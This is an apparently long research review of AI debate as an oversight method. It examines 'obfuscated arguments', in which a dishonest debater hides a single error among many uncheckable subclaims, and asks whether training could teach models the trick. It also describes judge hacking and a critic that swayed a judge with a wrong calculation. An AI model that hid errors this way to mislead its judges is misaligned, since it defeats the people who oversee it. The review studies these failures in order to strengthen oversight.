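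One of the honest trees already has about 30 nodes, with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement at the bottom is between a probability of roughly 100 percent and one of 96 percent. Suppose the honest debater says 99.9 percent and her opponent says 96. Under the logarithmic score, the judge should favour her only if at least 98.9 percent sure that the claim is true. Barnes and Christiano say that judges would often need to be at least 99 percent confident, which they call probably unreasonable. A layperson given a few minutes with one step of a physics argument will seldom be that confident.

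If the honest debater's argument has 30 independent steps and each is 96 percent likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is only 29 percent. Her opponent can therefore concede that each step is very likely right and still maintain that her argument probably fails.

The honest tree for the iceberg puzzle has more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches has reached an end. Its author thought the honest side would probably lose if one of the nodes went to the judge, because they hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it. The honest debater would have to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the air. A physicist can explain in one sentence why the water level stays the same. Making every step hold up against a determined opponent takes far more work, and the resulting explanation begins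 to look like an obfuscated argument.

### How much the human debates prove

Irving and others had already pointed out that debate could fail when good play required too much computation. Barnes and Christiano say their only new contribution is observing that a dishonest debater can frequently create such situations in ordinary language, in a way that is hard to tell from honest play. They support this claim of frequency with examples, but do not report how many debates included an obfuscated argument or how often the judges fell for one.

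They also built the obfuscated trees themselves and judged for themselves that the trees were hard to tell from honest arguments. A physicist who had not worked on the project might have found the errors quickly. When a commenter asked whether they had shown the debates to other experts, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically and would be excited to see someone do it. The commenter also wondered whether the finding was specific to physics, which nobody had tested either.

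Barnes told Filan in an interview that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. They had come up with some arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a person could probably get good at making them with practice. She didn't think they had established the problem firmly enough that other people should believe in it, but she was pessimistic. She thought rule changes had largely fixed ambiguity and evasion, while obfuscation needed a completely different approach.

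She also suggested that her ability to spot a suspicious argument depends on the subject. In mechanics, she might be suspicious of an argument that avoided energy, since arguments from energy are usually simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Obfuscation may therefore be harder to detect in fields where the judge doesn't know what a normal argument looks like.

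The examples are better evidence that people can construct obfuscated arguments than that debaters would use them to win. The people who drew the trees understood the weakness they were exploiting and had a method for exploiting it. The Bernoulli argument seems to have arisen without such a method, during an attempt to defend a wrong answer, so it is better evidence of what debaters would do. But Barnes argued both sides, so it shows only that one person couldn't find the flaw in her own argument.

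The debaters also had easier ways to cheat. Barnes and Christiano found that obfuscated arguments could cause confusion in free-text debates too, but they thought the benefit was less obvious there because a dishonest debater could already be vague, change the subject or deliberately misinterpret the opponent. A debater who can win by being vague has little reason to build a large tree of half-believed claims. If models behave similarly, debates with loose rules could contain few obfuscated arguments even if the models were capable of making them.

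Barnes suggested in the comments that models might manage the strategy even though humans "aren't naturally very good" at it. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the strategy requires many subclaims with close to even odds, and a model can generate and rate thousands of candidates. Since models might succeed where humans fail, a failure by human volunteers to produce convincing obfuscated arguments would not have shown that models were safe from them. Barnes and Christiano thought machine learning experiments or theory would be better than more human debates for studying the approaches they were considering next. By the time of the interview, Barnes had stopped working on debate.

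### Later debates about short stories

Researchers at New York University returned to human debate, using a reading comprehension task much like the one the OpenAI team had tried and dropped. The debaters had read a long passage that the judge had not, which was a simple way to create a gap in knowledge. The verdicts were also easy to check because the questions had known answers.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a passage to write one argument for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and one for a wrong answer. People who had not read the full passage then chose between the answers. The arguments did not make them more accurate. Short extracts that people had selected from the passage did help when shown without arguments.

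The participants in that experiment did not reply to each other, so it could not test whether an honest debater can find the flaw in an opponent's case. The same group's follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counterarguments. Judges did about as well with the arguments as without them. This result counts against debate, but one round of replies is too short to follow a disputed claim through its subclaims, which is where obfuscation causes problems.

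Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). As Julian Michael recounts in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, they hired half of the university's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge had not read the story, but debaters could show passages from it that the system certified as genuine. Judges picked the correct answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. The debates were also only 68 percent as long as the consultancies. Michael adds that judges' confidence matched their accuracy more closely in debate, but cautions that the study covered only one kind of task.

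None of the three studies reports an obfuscated argument in Barnes and Christiano's sense. Such an argument needs many claims that neither side can check, which is unlikely with stories of this length because a debater can reread 8,000 words in about half an hour.

If the opponent says that a character knew about the theft, the honest debater can look for the scene that proves otherwise and show it to the judge. Even questions of interpretation, such as what a character intended, seldom require a chain of hundreds of inferences. The 84 percent figure is good evidence that an opponent helps when the debaters can find the errors in each other's arguments and prove them with a quotation. The physics puzzles caused trouble because the debaters often could not find the errors or prove them.

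## What have experiments with prompted models been able to detect?

The first attempts to replace human debaters with language models went badly. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) recount in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that when the New York University team replaced its student debaters with GPT-4, the debates no longer helped the judge. Newer models soon did better, and much of what researchers know about AI debate now comes from inference-only experiments. Researchers designed these experiments to measure judges' accuracy, not to find obfuscated arguments, so their value as evidence about obfuscation depends on whether such arguments could have come up and whether anyone would have noticed them.

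### Stories that the judge cannot read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found clear gains from debate. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story of roughly 5,000 words and defended different answers to a question about it. The experimenters assigned the sides. In each of three rounds, the debaters simultaneously wrote up to 150 words each. They could quote the story, and a software tool checked their quotations against the text. The judge saw the debate but not the story.

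A GPT-4-Turbo judge picked the correct answer 76 percent of the time after a debate, 54 percent after a consultancy and 48 percent with no help. Human judges scored 88, 78 and 60 percent in the same conditions. The model judge scored 92.5 percent when it could read the whole story, so debate recovered much of the accuracy it lost by not seeing the text.

Khan and colleagues also rated debaters by how often they convinced the judge. On these stories, more persuasive debaters gained more from defending the correct answer, whereas judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. If dishonest debaters had been winning with obfuscated arguments, or with any other trick that improves with skill, we would instead expect the honest side's advantage to shrink among the best debaters.

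The team then read every debate that a human judge had got wrong, along with the judge's explanation. The most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. An honest debater who could not find the flaw in an obfuscated argument would also look weak, so obfuscation could still explain some of these losses. But a poor choice of quotations suggests that the debater failed to use better evidence in the story.

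Khan and colleagues expect that without the quotation tool, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge would have no way of knowing. With the tool, an honest debater can usually find and quote the passage that refutes a false claim, so the task has the same limitation as the human debates about stories.

### Questions that the judge can see in full

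A very capable AI system will probably differ from its supervisors in reasoning ability as well as in what it has read. Kenton and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team with the same lead author as the 2026 work on debate training, therefore added questions that the debaters and the judge could all see in full. They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for three rounds, and models of varying strength judged the debates.

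Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. But on text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters could, judges often did about as well by answering alone. Of the four judges, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better after a debate than alone. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and the weakest and strongest judges did worse. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so their arguments could add little.

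Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy. A debater could use later rounds to break a disputed claim into subclaims and argue about those, so either these debaters weren't doing that or it wasn't helping the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that training might change this if models learn to use the extra rounds to answer their opponent's previous claims.

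They also looked at what happens when a debater chooses its own side, reusing existing debates in which a debater's assigned answer matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. On the text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was correct 84 percent of the time. When it was wrong, judges caught the mistake much more often in debate than in consultancy. This is encouraging for debate in general, but a model that picks a wrong answer presumably believes it, whereas obfuscation involves defending an answer that both debaters know is false.

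A replication later in 2024 focused on grade-school math. The experimenters generated wrong answers, with proofs, to 100 problems and tested seven debaters with four judges. Debate slightly outperformed consultancy but did not consistently beat a judge working alone. Unlike in the story experiments, judges did not become more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

The setup explains that last result more simply than the idea that better debaters were getting better at hiding errors. Each debater spoke only once, so neither could reply to the other's proof, and a judge who can do the arithmetic needs a debater less than one who can't see the story. A grade-school problem also takes only a few lines of arithmetic. A model that recalculates each line will find the wrong one, so a debater can't hide an error from an equally capable opponent.

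### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used competitive programming and harder puzzles, which leave more room for errors. A proposer solved a problem, and a critic read the solution and said whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

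The main measure was macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores poorly on it. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the proposer, a judge that approved every solution would have been right 60.8 percent of the time but would have had a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

Debate improved on consultancy in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. On the puzzles, it raised macro-F1 from 0.77 to 0.91 for a Gemini pairing and from 0.62 to 0.77 for a Claude pairing. On programming, it raised macro-F1 from 0.69 to 0.83 for the larger of two Qwen pairings. The smaller Qwen pairing and a pairing of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models gained almost nothing.

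Elasky and colleagues explain the difference by noting that debate helped only when the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw just the solution. In all five pairings, the critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but that wasn't enough for debate to help. When they replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with the stronger model that was already debating, the advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 0.14 to 0.03, because the new judge needed less help. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

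The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the reviewed transcripts with correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent when there was one.

Cases where the critic is wrong are especially relevant to obfuscation. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a blog post about the same project, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of relevant cases that it identifies, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. They think the judge was probably accepting the critic's opinion without checking it, even though it was prompted to verify the solution itself. In the paper, this judge did its own checking in nearly all the reviewed cases, but those were cases where it had reached a correct verdict. Questions that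 fool the critic are also likely to be harder, which would account for some of the drop in recall.

The critic usually erred by approving wrong solutions rather than by inventing objections to correct ones. So a wrong answer that got past the critic had a good chance of getting past the judge too. An obfuscated argument could exploit that weakness, but we can't tell from these experiments whether any did, because they measured whether the critic recognised a wrong solution, not whether it could find the error. A critic might solve a problem independently, get a different answer and disagree with the proposer, but be unable to find the bad step in the proposer's reasoning. That critic would be in the same position as an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, but would get the same score as a critic that had found the step.

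In programming, a critic can also avoid the problem by naming an input for which the program gives the wrong output, without having to locate the faulty line. Likewise, a critic can reject a puzzle solution by pointing to a square that breaks the rule. In both cases one counterexample is enough, however long the explanation that came with the solution.

The blog post adds olympiad-style mathematics, where a single counterexample is less likely to be available. With mathematics included, debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings across all the subjects. The gains in mathematics are smaller relative to a judge who saw the proposer's solution but no further speeches. For the gpt-oss pairing, macro-F1 was 0.75 after debate, 0.68 after consultancy, and 0.75 with the solution alone. In that pairing, debate seems mainly to have avoided the harm done by consultancy's one-sided advocacy.

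Rebuttals added almost nothing in the pairings where debate helped. When the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first response, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. Kenton and colleagues found much the same in 2024 with fewer rounds. This is good news for inexpensive, accurate grading. But the strategy Barnes and Christiano described becomes useful only when the honest debater has to pursue an error through several rounds, and the verdicts in these debates rarely depended on the later rounds.

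Elasky and colleagues say that the worry about obfuscated arguments "does not directly apply" to their protocol, because the formal analysis assumes a different debate structure and specific differences in computing power. That is a fair point about the theorem, but obfuscated arguments can arise in practice without either condition. Barnes ran into them while arguing with herself about water pipes. A better reason why the worry doesn't directly apply is that Elasky and colleagues' proposer was trying to answer correctly, so it had a false answer to defend only if it made a mistake.

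A commenter on the post objected that the set-up was not adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its position so that debate and consultancy would differ only in whether there was a critic. They intend to train models under both this format and a zero-sum one.

### Facts about unfamiliar technology

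In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it was only doing exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement for three turns of up to 100 words.

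The judges gave an answer before and after reading a debate. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. After a consultancy, it was 48.8 percent, slightly lower than before the consultancy. The AI judges were much more accurate before the debate, and their results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

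Even after a debate, people chose the false statement about 42 percent of the time, so dishonest debaters often won, and they didn't need obfuscated arguments to do it. A debater who knows the history of supersonic flight can immediately identify the false statement, but has difficulty convincing a stranger. The debaters had no source text to quote, so the judge had to weigh one plausible account against another.

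Carro and colleagues describe their task as structurally simple and say its difficulty comes from specialised content rather than long chains of reasoning. They add that using assigned statements tests average-case robustness. A worst-case test would let a dishonest debater search for the claim most likely to fool the judge, which is closer to what training might do.

### Could an obfuscated argument have appeared?

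Whether an argument in one of these debates could have met Barnes and Christiano's definition depends mainly on the conditions in the table.

| Study | Length of debate | Sides | Recursion | What could settle the dispute | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 3 rounds, 150 words each per round | Assigned | No | A checked quotation | Judge accuracy, win rates, causes of human judges' errors |
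| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | 3 rounds, or 1 | Assigned, or chosen by one debater | No | A quotation, a known fact or a short calculation | Judge accuracy, win rates |
| Mathematics replication | 1 turn | Assigned | No | A short calculation | Judge accuracy, win rates |
| Elasky and colleagues | Solution, critic's response, 2 rounds of speeches | Critic chooses | No | A failing input, a wrong square or a recalculation | Whether critic and judge recognise wrong solutions |
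| Carro and colleagues | 3 turns of 100 words | Assigned | No | A known fact | Judge accuracy before and after |

The absence of recursion matters more than the word limits. A recursive debate can have a short transcript that covers only a small part of a huge argument. In these five studies, the judge read the whole debate, so the argument contained only what the debaters had room to write. At about ten words per claim, a debater could make about 45 claims in Khan and colleagues' experiment and 30 in Carro and colleagues', few enough for an opponent to check them all.

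In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran recursive AI debates with a very small model, but for the version without training they measured only how well the model's stated probabilities matched the truth.

### Why nobody has reported one

None of these experiments shows how often prompted debaters use obfuscated arguments. The debaters may never have tried them, the tasks may not have allowed them, or the researchers' methods may have been unable to detect them.

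The tasks using stories, grade-school mathematics and facts about technology left little room for obfuscated arguments, which is enough to explain why none turned up. The honest debater could find the error by rereading the story, redoing the calculation or recalling the relevant fact. Even a debater trying to use Barnes and Christiano's method would have struggled to find enough subclaims whose truth its opponent couldn't determine. We therefore learn very little about the debaters from the absence of obfuscated arguments on these tasks.

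That explanation is weaker for competitive programming and olympiad mathematics, where a long solution to a hard problem could well contain an error that an equally capable model can't find. The more likely explanation there is that the measures would not have revealed an obfuscated argument. A judge's accuracy falls in the same way whether the honest side lost to an obfuscated argument, misread the problem or wrote badly. Reading transcripts may not help either. Kenton and colleagues found the arguments in their 2024 debates cogent and well structured, but a good obfuscated argument would be too. To recognise one, a researcher has to know where the error is and establish that the opponent could not have found it.

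There is some indirect evidence that prompted debaters would not have tried to obfuscate. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both point out that developers had already trained the models used in their experiments to be honest, which may have made them poor advocates for false answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful. Carro and colleagues worried that two truthful debaters might drift towards the same position in different words, so they required each to keep to a consistent line of argument. A model reluctant to defend a plain falsehood seems unlikely to invent an elaborate way of hiding one. But it might still obfuscate sometimes, and no one has observed these models on a task where obfuscation was both possible and useful.

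None of the five studies measured how often prompted debaters obfuscate, though it is reasonable to guess that they rarely do. Measuring this would not take an enormous sample, given a task with room for obfuscation and a reliable way to recognise it. If researchers examined 300 arguments for false answers on such a task and found no obfuscation, they could be about 95 percent confident that the rate on that task was below 1 percent. The five studies generated far more arguments than that, but without a suitable task or a reliable way to recognise obfuscation.

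### Giving a debater the recipe

We could still learn something important from a prompted model if the experimenter explained obfuscation to it rather than waiting for it to think of the strategy. The experimenter would give the model Barnes and Christiano's recipe, assign it a false answer and see whether an equally capable opponent could find the error. No published study seems to have done this.

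The experiment would need questions that both models can answer correctly, which the experimenter could check beforehand by asking each model every question several times. The dishonest debater would then build a tree of subclaims, and a second copy of the same model would try to name the false one. To tell whether the second copy had picked the right one, the experimenter would need to check the subclaims by some means unavailable to the debaters, such as a long computation.

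If the opponent can only guess, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts, it should find the error in about 3 percent of arguments with 32 leaves. Over 200 such arguments, finding the error six times would be no better than chance, while finding it 60 times would show that the dishonest debater had not hidden it well. The opponent should also examine sound arguments of the same size. If it claims to find errors in those just as often, its objections don't help a judge tell flawed arguments from sound ones, even when some of the objections are right.

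Success would show that the strategy works between equally capable debaters and that models can carry it out in ordinary language. It would also be stronger evidence than the physics trees from 2020, because an experiment with models could use new opponents, many questions and a known error in every tree.

A prompted model's failure would be harder to interpret. The recipe requires subclaims whose truth is uncertain, and a model that can't judge its own uncertainty may choose ones that are obviously false. Honesty training might also make it follow the instructions less than fully. A stronger model, or one trained on the task, could succeed where this one failed.

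It would also be useful to compare the obfuscation recipe with a plain instruction to defend the false answer as persuasively as possible. If the plain instruction won 30 percent of debates and the recipe won 50 percent, training could reinforce obfuscation whenever a debater happened to try it. But if confident exaggeration also won 50 percent, the reward would not favor obfuscation, which is much harder to carry out.

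Neither result would be evidence that training leads debaters to obfuscate, because the debater would have got the idea from the prompt. Reinforcement learning has to start from what the model writes without instructions for obfuscating. The experiment could also help show how often the model obfuscates without them, if the researchers ran the plain instruction on the same questions and counted the obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues say they intend to "engineer failures" in debate protocols to test the theory behind them, and giving a debater instructions for obfuscating would be one way to do it.

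## Why might training find a strategy that sampling misses?

Best-of-N selection draws all its samples from one fixed model, while reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the model and samples from the new version. A strategy too rare to appear in the first batch of samples might therefore become common after a few hundred updates. Whether this could happen with obfuscation depends on how rare it is at the start and on whether partial versions of it win debates.

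### How far selection can move a model

Suppose a model uses some strategy in a fraction p of its arguments. Best-of-N can return one of these arguments only if at least one is among the N samples. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is at most Np. So even if the judge always prefers the strategy, best-of-20 makes it at most 20 times as common.

Researchers measure the overall change in a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that for best-of-N this divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. Earlier papers had treated this upper bound as the exact value.

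The formula comes from ranking the model's possible outputs by the judge's score. Let u be the fraction of outputs that score no higher than a given one. Selecting the best of N multiplies that output's probability by about N × u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the formula. With N = 20, the top-scoring output becomes 20 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile becomes 2.7 times as likely, and those below about the 85th percentile become less likely. The divergence is at most 2.05 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

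The true figure can be much lower. If a model has only two possible outputs and they are equally likely, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large N is.

Raising N increases the possible divergence from the original model only slowly. Best-of-1,000 allows at most 5.9 nats, while a model that used a one-in-a-million strategy every time would be 13.8 nats from where it started. However, Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-N often achieves a higher win rate than reinforcement learning at the same divergence.

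Reinforcement learning has no ceiling of this kind. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the divergence from the original model times a constant β. The policy that does best under this rule multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a one-in-a-million strategy always wins and everything else wins half the time:

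| Penalty β | Odds of using the strategy multiply by | Final share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 0.03 | 17 million | 95% |

Training may never reach the policies that would score best, because the algorithm cannot compare every possible output. It can only reward a strategy that it has sampled.

### A strategy that appears once in a million tries

A strategy can easily be this rare if it takes several steps. If an obfuscated argument requires ten separate choices, and an untrained debater makes each one a quarter of the time, it will make all ten in about one in a million arguments. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the same difficulty in reasoning tasks, where the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning chain.

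Best-of-20 would include such an argument on about one question in 50,000. An even chance of seeing one on a given question would take about 693,000 samples. Training with 1,000 samples per step does not do much better at first, because the strategy appears only about once in 1,000 steps. In a run of 100 steps, it has roughly a one in ten chance of appearing.

Small gains during training can compound. If every update raised the odds of using the strategy by 2 percent, about 700 updates would multiply those odds by a million. But something has to produce those gains, and a single lucky win changes the weights very little.

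*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how many successes training needs in a small artificial world. The researchers trained language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A player should usually switch tools after two failures with the key. The researchers controlled how often players in the training puzzles switched in time, then applied reinforcement learning to the models.

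Their algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that group. The researchers could predict whether the model would learn to switch in a given run by using only its behaviour before training to estimate how many groups would contain at least one winning switch. The chance of learning was 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80.

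A debater that comes across a strategy once in 1,000 steps would need about 35,000 steps to come across it 35 times. This figure is illustrative, since the threshold of 35 is specific to the puzzles and training settings studied, and the largest model had 85 million parameters. Debate may also favour a rare strategy less than the puzzles do. In the puzzles, the key never works once the lock has changed, so a winning switch stands out from the rest of its group. In a debate, ordinary arguments also win, so training reinforces them at the same time.

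This kind of competition also occurred in the puzzle models. When the switch appeared in 1 of every 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Training kept rewarding the key, which usually works, and reduced the model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. So training can make a rare strategy rarer, even if that strategy would win more often.

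The strategy still matters, because with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before. The results were also close to all or nothing. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules, 53 did for all nine, and 19 fell in between. Near the threshold, two runs with the same settings could have opposite results. If one short run of debate training produces no obfuscated arguments, a longer run or even a repeat of the same one might still produce them.

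When the researchers divided a training budget for the puzzles into eight separate runs, each starting from the original model, successes fell from nine in ten to three in ten. Best-of-N also starts again from the original model on every question. When a run did learn to switch, it learned a general habit. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on a particular rule, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A debater could similarly learn to rely on uncheckable claims where they work, and then do so on every question.

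### When part of a strategy already pays

The ten-choice strategy is much easier to find if each choice helps a little on its own. In a batch of 1,000 arguments, about 250 make any given choice, which is enough for training to reinforce a choice with a modest advantage over many steps. Suppose this raises the frequency of each choice from 25 to 50 percent. All ten then occur together in one argument out of 1,024, or about once per step. At 75 percent each, the full strategy appears in 5.6 percent of arguments. Training can therefore reach the full strategy even if no argument in the early batches contains all ten choices.

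If a strategy consists of ten choices that help a debater win only in combination, training can't learn this from the verdicts until the debater happens to make all ten in the same debate. It is therefore important to know whether a debater that has learned half of an obfuscation strategy wins more often than one that has learned none of it.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show how much partial credit can matter in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a single competition mathematics problem that it initially solved 3.9 percent of the time. When they rewarded only the correct final answer, the success rate rose to 10.2 percent. When a second model also gave credit for five steps towards the solution, the rate rose to 92.2 percent. The trained model had combined partial steps into solutions that differed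 from the reference solution.

They also trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete quotation. A model that initially produced it 3.5 percent of the time made no visible progress for about 40 steps, but ended at 99.9 percent. One that began at 0.3 percent ended at 0.7 percent.

These starting rates are thousands of times higher than one in a million. The experimenters also knew the solution and designed the partial credit to lead to it. Nobody designing a debate would set out to give partial credit for progress towards an obfuscated argument, so debaters would get it only if the judge happened to favour partly obfuscated arguments.

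Partial credit doesn't always work. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several methods on a graph-search task that their model had never solved. Rewarding partial progress failed, as did encouraging varied attempts. The model eventually solved the task after they added easier versions of it to the training set.

This suggests another way training could lead to obfuscation. A set of debate questions will include some where the opponent is weak and a short argument with one hidden error is enough to win. The debater could learn to hide errors on those questions and then do the same on questions that need longer arguments.

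Progress may also be invisible for a long time. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a model trained on programming problems. The model first received credit for each test its program passed, then only for passing all of them. In the second phase, its success rate stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps before it suddenly found the key strategy. An experimenter who stopped after 400 of those steps would have concluded that the model couldn't learn it.

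### Could a debater reach obfuscation one step at a time?

Longer arguments would be a natural first step toward obfuscation, and debaters could plausibly learn to write them early in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that, among models trained on people's preferences between answers, small models and models kept close to their starting point rely more on simple features such as length.

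Whether extra length then leads towards obfuscation depends on how the opponent looks for errors. Suppose the judge and opponent read the whole argument, which has one false claim, and the opponent can check 20 claims. Going from 5 claims to 20 gains the dishonest debater nothing, because the opponent still finds the error every time. At 40 claims the error survives half the time, and at 80 it survives three-quarters of the time. If the rules cap the length of speeches, the debater may never reach the lengths at which the reward starts to rise.

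In recursive debate, training can find the strategy more gradually. If the honest debater sometimes chooses the wrong branch, each extra level improves the dishonest debater's chances, so training can reinforce partial progress from the start.

All this assumes that the longer argument still contains only one error. A debater that writes more in defence of a false answer will probably make more false claims, and each one gives the opponent something else to attack. Barnes and Christiano's recipe avoids this by choosing subclaims that keep the number of errors at one. A debater that has learned to write at length but not to choose subclaims carefully may do worse than one that tells a short, plausible lie. Training would then discourage obfuscation before the debater learned to do it well.

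Debaters can also earn the same reward with easier tricks, but the incentive to obfuscate should grow as developers stop those tricks and the opponent gets better at refuting simple lies.

A gradual path to obfuscation therefore seems possible, especially in recursive debates where the opponent sometimes makes mistakes, but there is no direct evidence of one. Researchers could look for it without training anything, by writing arguments that are one-quarter, half and fully obfuscated and comparing how often each wins. If only the fully obfuscated arguments won more often than a plain lie, training would have to find them by luck.

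### Three ways to learn about training without training

Inference-only experiments vary widely in how much they can show about a later training run. The simplest run a set of debates and compute statistics, such as how often the judge is right or how closely the proposer's reward tracks the correctness of its answer. Most of the experiments with prompted debaters are of this kind. They describe the model at its starting point, so they indicate which way the first updates would push it, and they also help find faults in the prompts. They cannot show behaviour that appears only after the model has changed.

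Repeated sampling goes further by drawing many outputs for the same question and giving more weight to those that win, using either best-of-N or the exponential formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. This estimates how the model would behave under moderate optimisation pressure. But it can only reweight behaviour that already appears in the samples, and when the winning behaviour is rare, the estimate depends on the few samples that happen to contain it.

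An experimenter can also simulate the optimisation, either by putting earlier debates and their results into the debater's prompt so that it can adjust its approach, or by searching automatically for prompts that win more often. Either method could find strategies that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. However, a model that reads its past results may reason openly about how to persuade the judge, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens whatever happened to win, with or without such reasoning. The model can carry out any strategy that turns up in a simulation, but training might find that strategy by a different route or not at all.

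### A tree of sampled debates

Arcadia Alignment has made the most thorough use of repeated sampling in debate so far. For each question, its researchers sampled 50 solutions from a proposer, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A judge then scored every path through this tree. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model. One question took about 52,500 calls to the debater, which cost about $500, and judging added about $3.

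They then applied best-of-N to each move, starting with the last and working backwards. In the version without rebuttals, they first imagined a critic that draws m critiques of a solution and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. The solution's value is its average score against that critic. They next imagined a proposer that draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest value, and they checked whether that solution was correct. Because they had the whole tree, they could vary n and m separately without drawing new samples.

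The main results cover 28 questions: programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The team chose questions that the proposer got right more than 5% but at most 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

With no critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but led to judge hacking on the programming problems. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on programming and on Lean, where the win rate fell and accuracy rose. Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming and the puzzles but lowered it on Lean. On programming and the puzzles, debate helped more than giving the proposer a similar amount of additional thinking, so the benefit did not come only from extra text. On Lean, the additional thinking helped more than debate.

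Optimising the critic made no detectable difference overall. An ordinary prompted critic did about as well as one selected from ten. The researchers don't conclude that training a critic is useless, because their estimates became noisier as they selected harder, which could have hidden a small benefit. A follow-up analysis in a comment on the post separates two effects of drawing more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one helped very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

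The results for individual programming problems are more relevant to obfuscation. On five of the ten problems, the critic did better with selection because it could work out an input on which the program failed. On another, the critic could not find such an input even in the best of its ten critiques, and selection made the outcome worse. The critic was then in much the same position as an honest debater who cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

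One of Arcadia Alignment's examples of a successful critique persuaded the judge with a wrong calculation. The program used a guessed formula for the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a tree. For a tree with a centre and two branches of one step each, the formula gives 6. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to the first tip, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other tip. A weak critique miscalculated the answer as 6 and found no fault, leaving the program with a 59 percent chance of winning. The selected critique was right that the formula fails on this tree, but it miscalculated the answer as 4, and the program's chance of winning still fell to zero.

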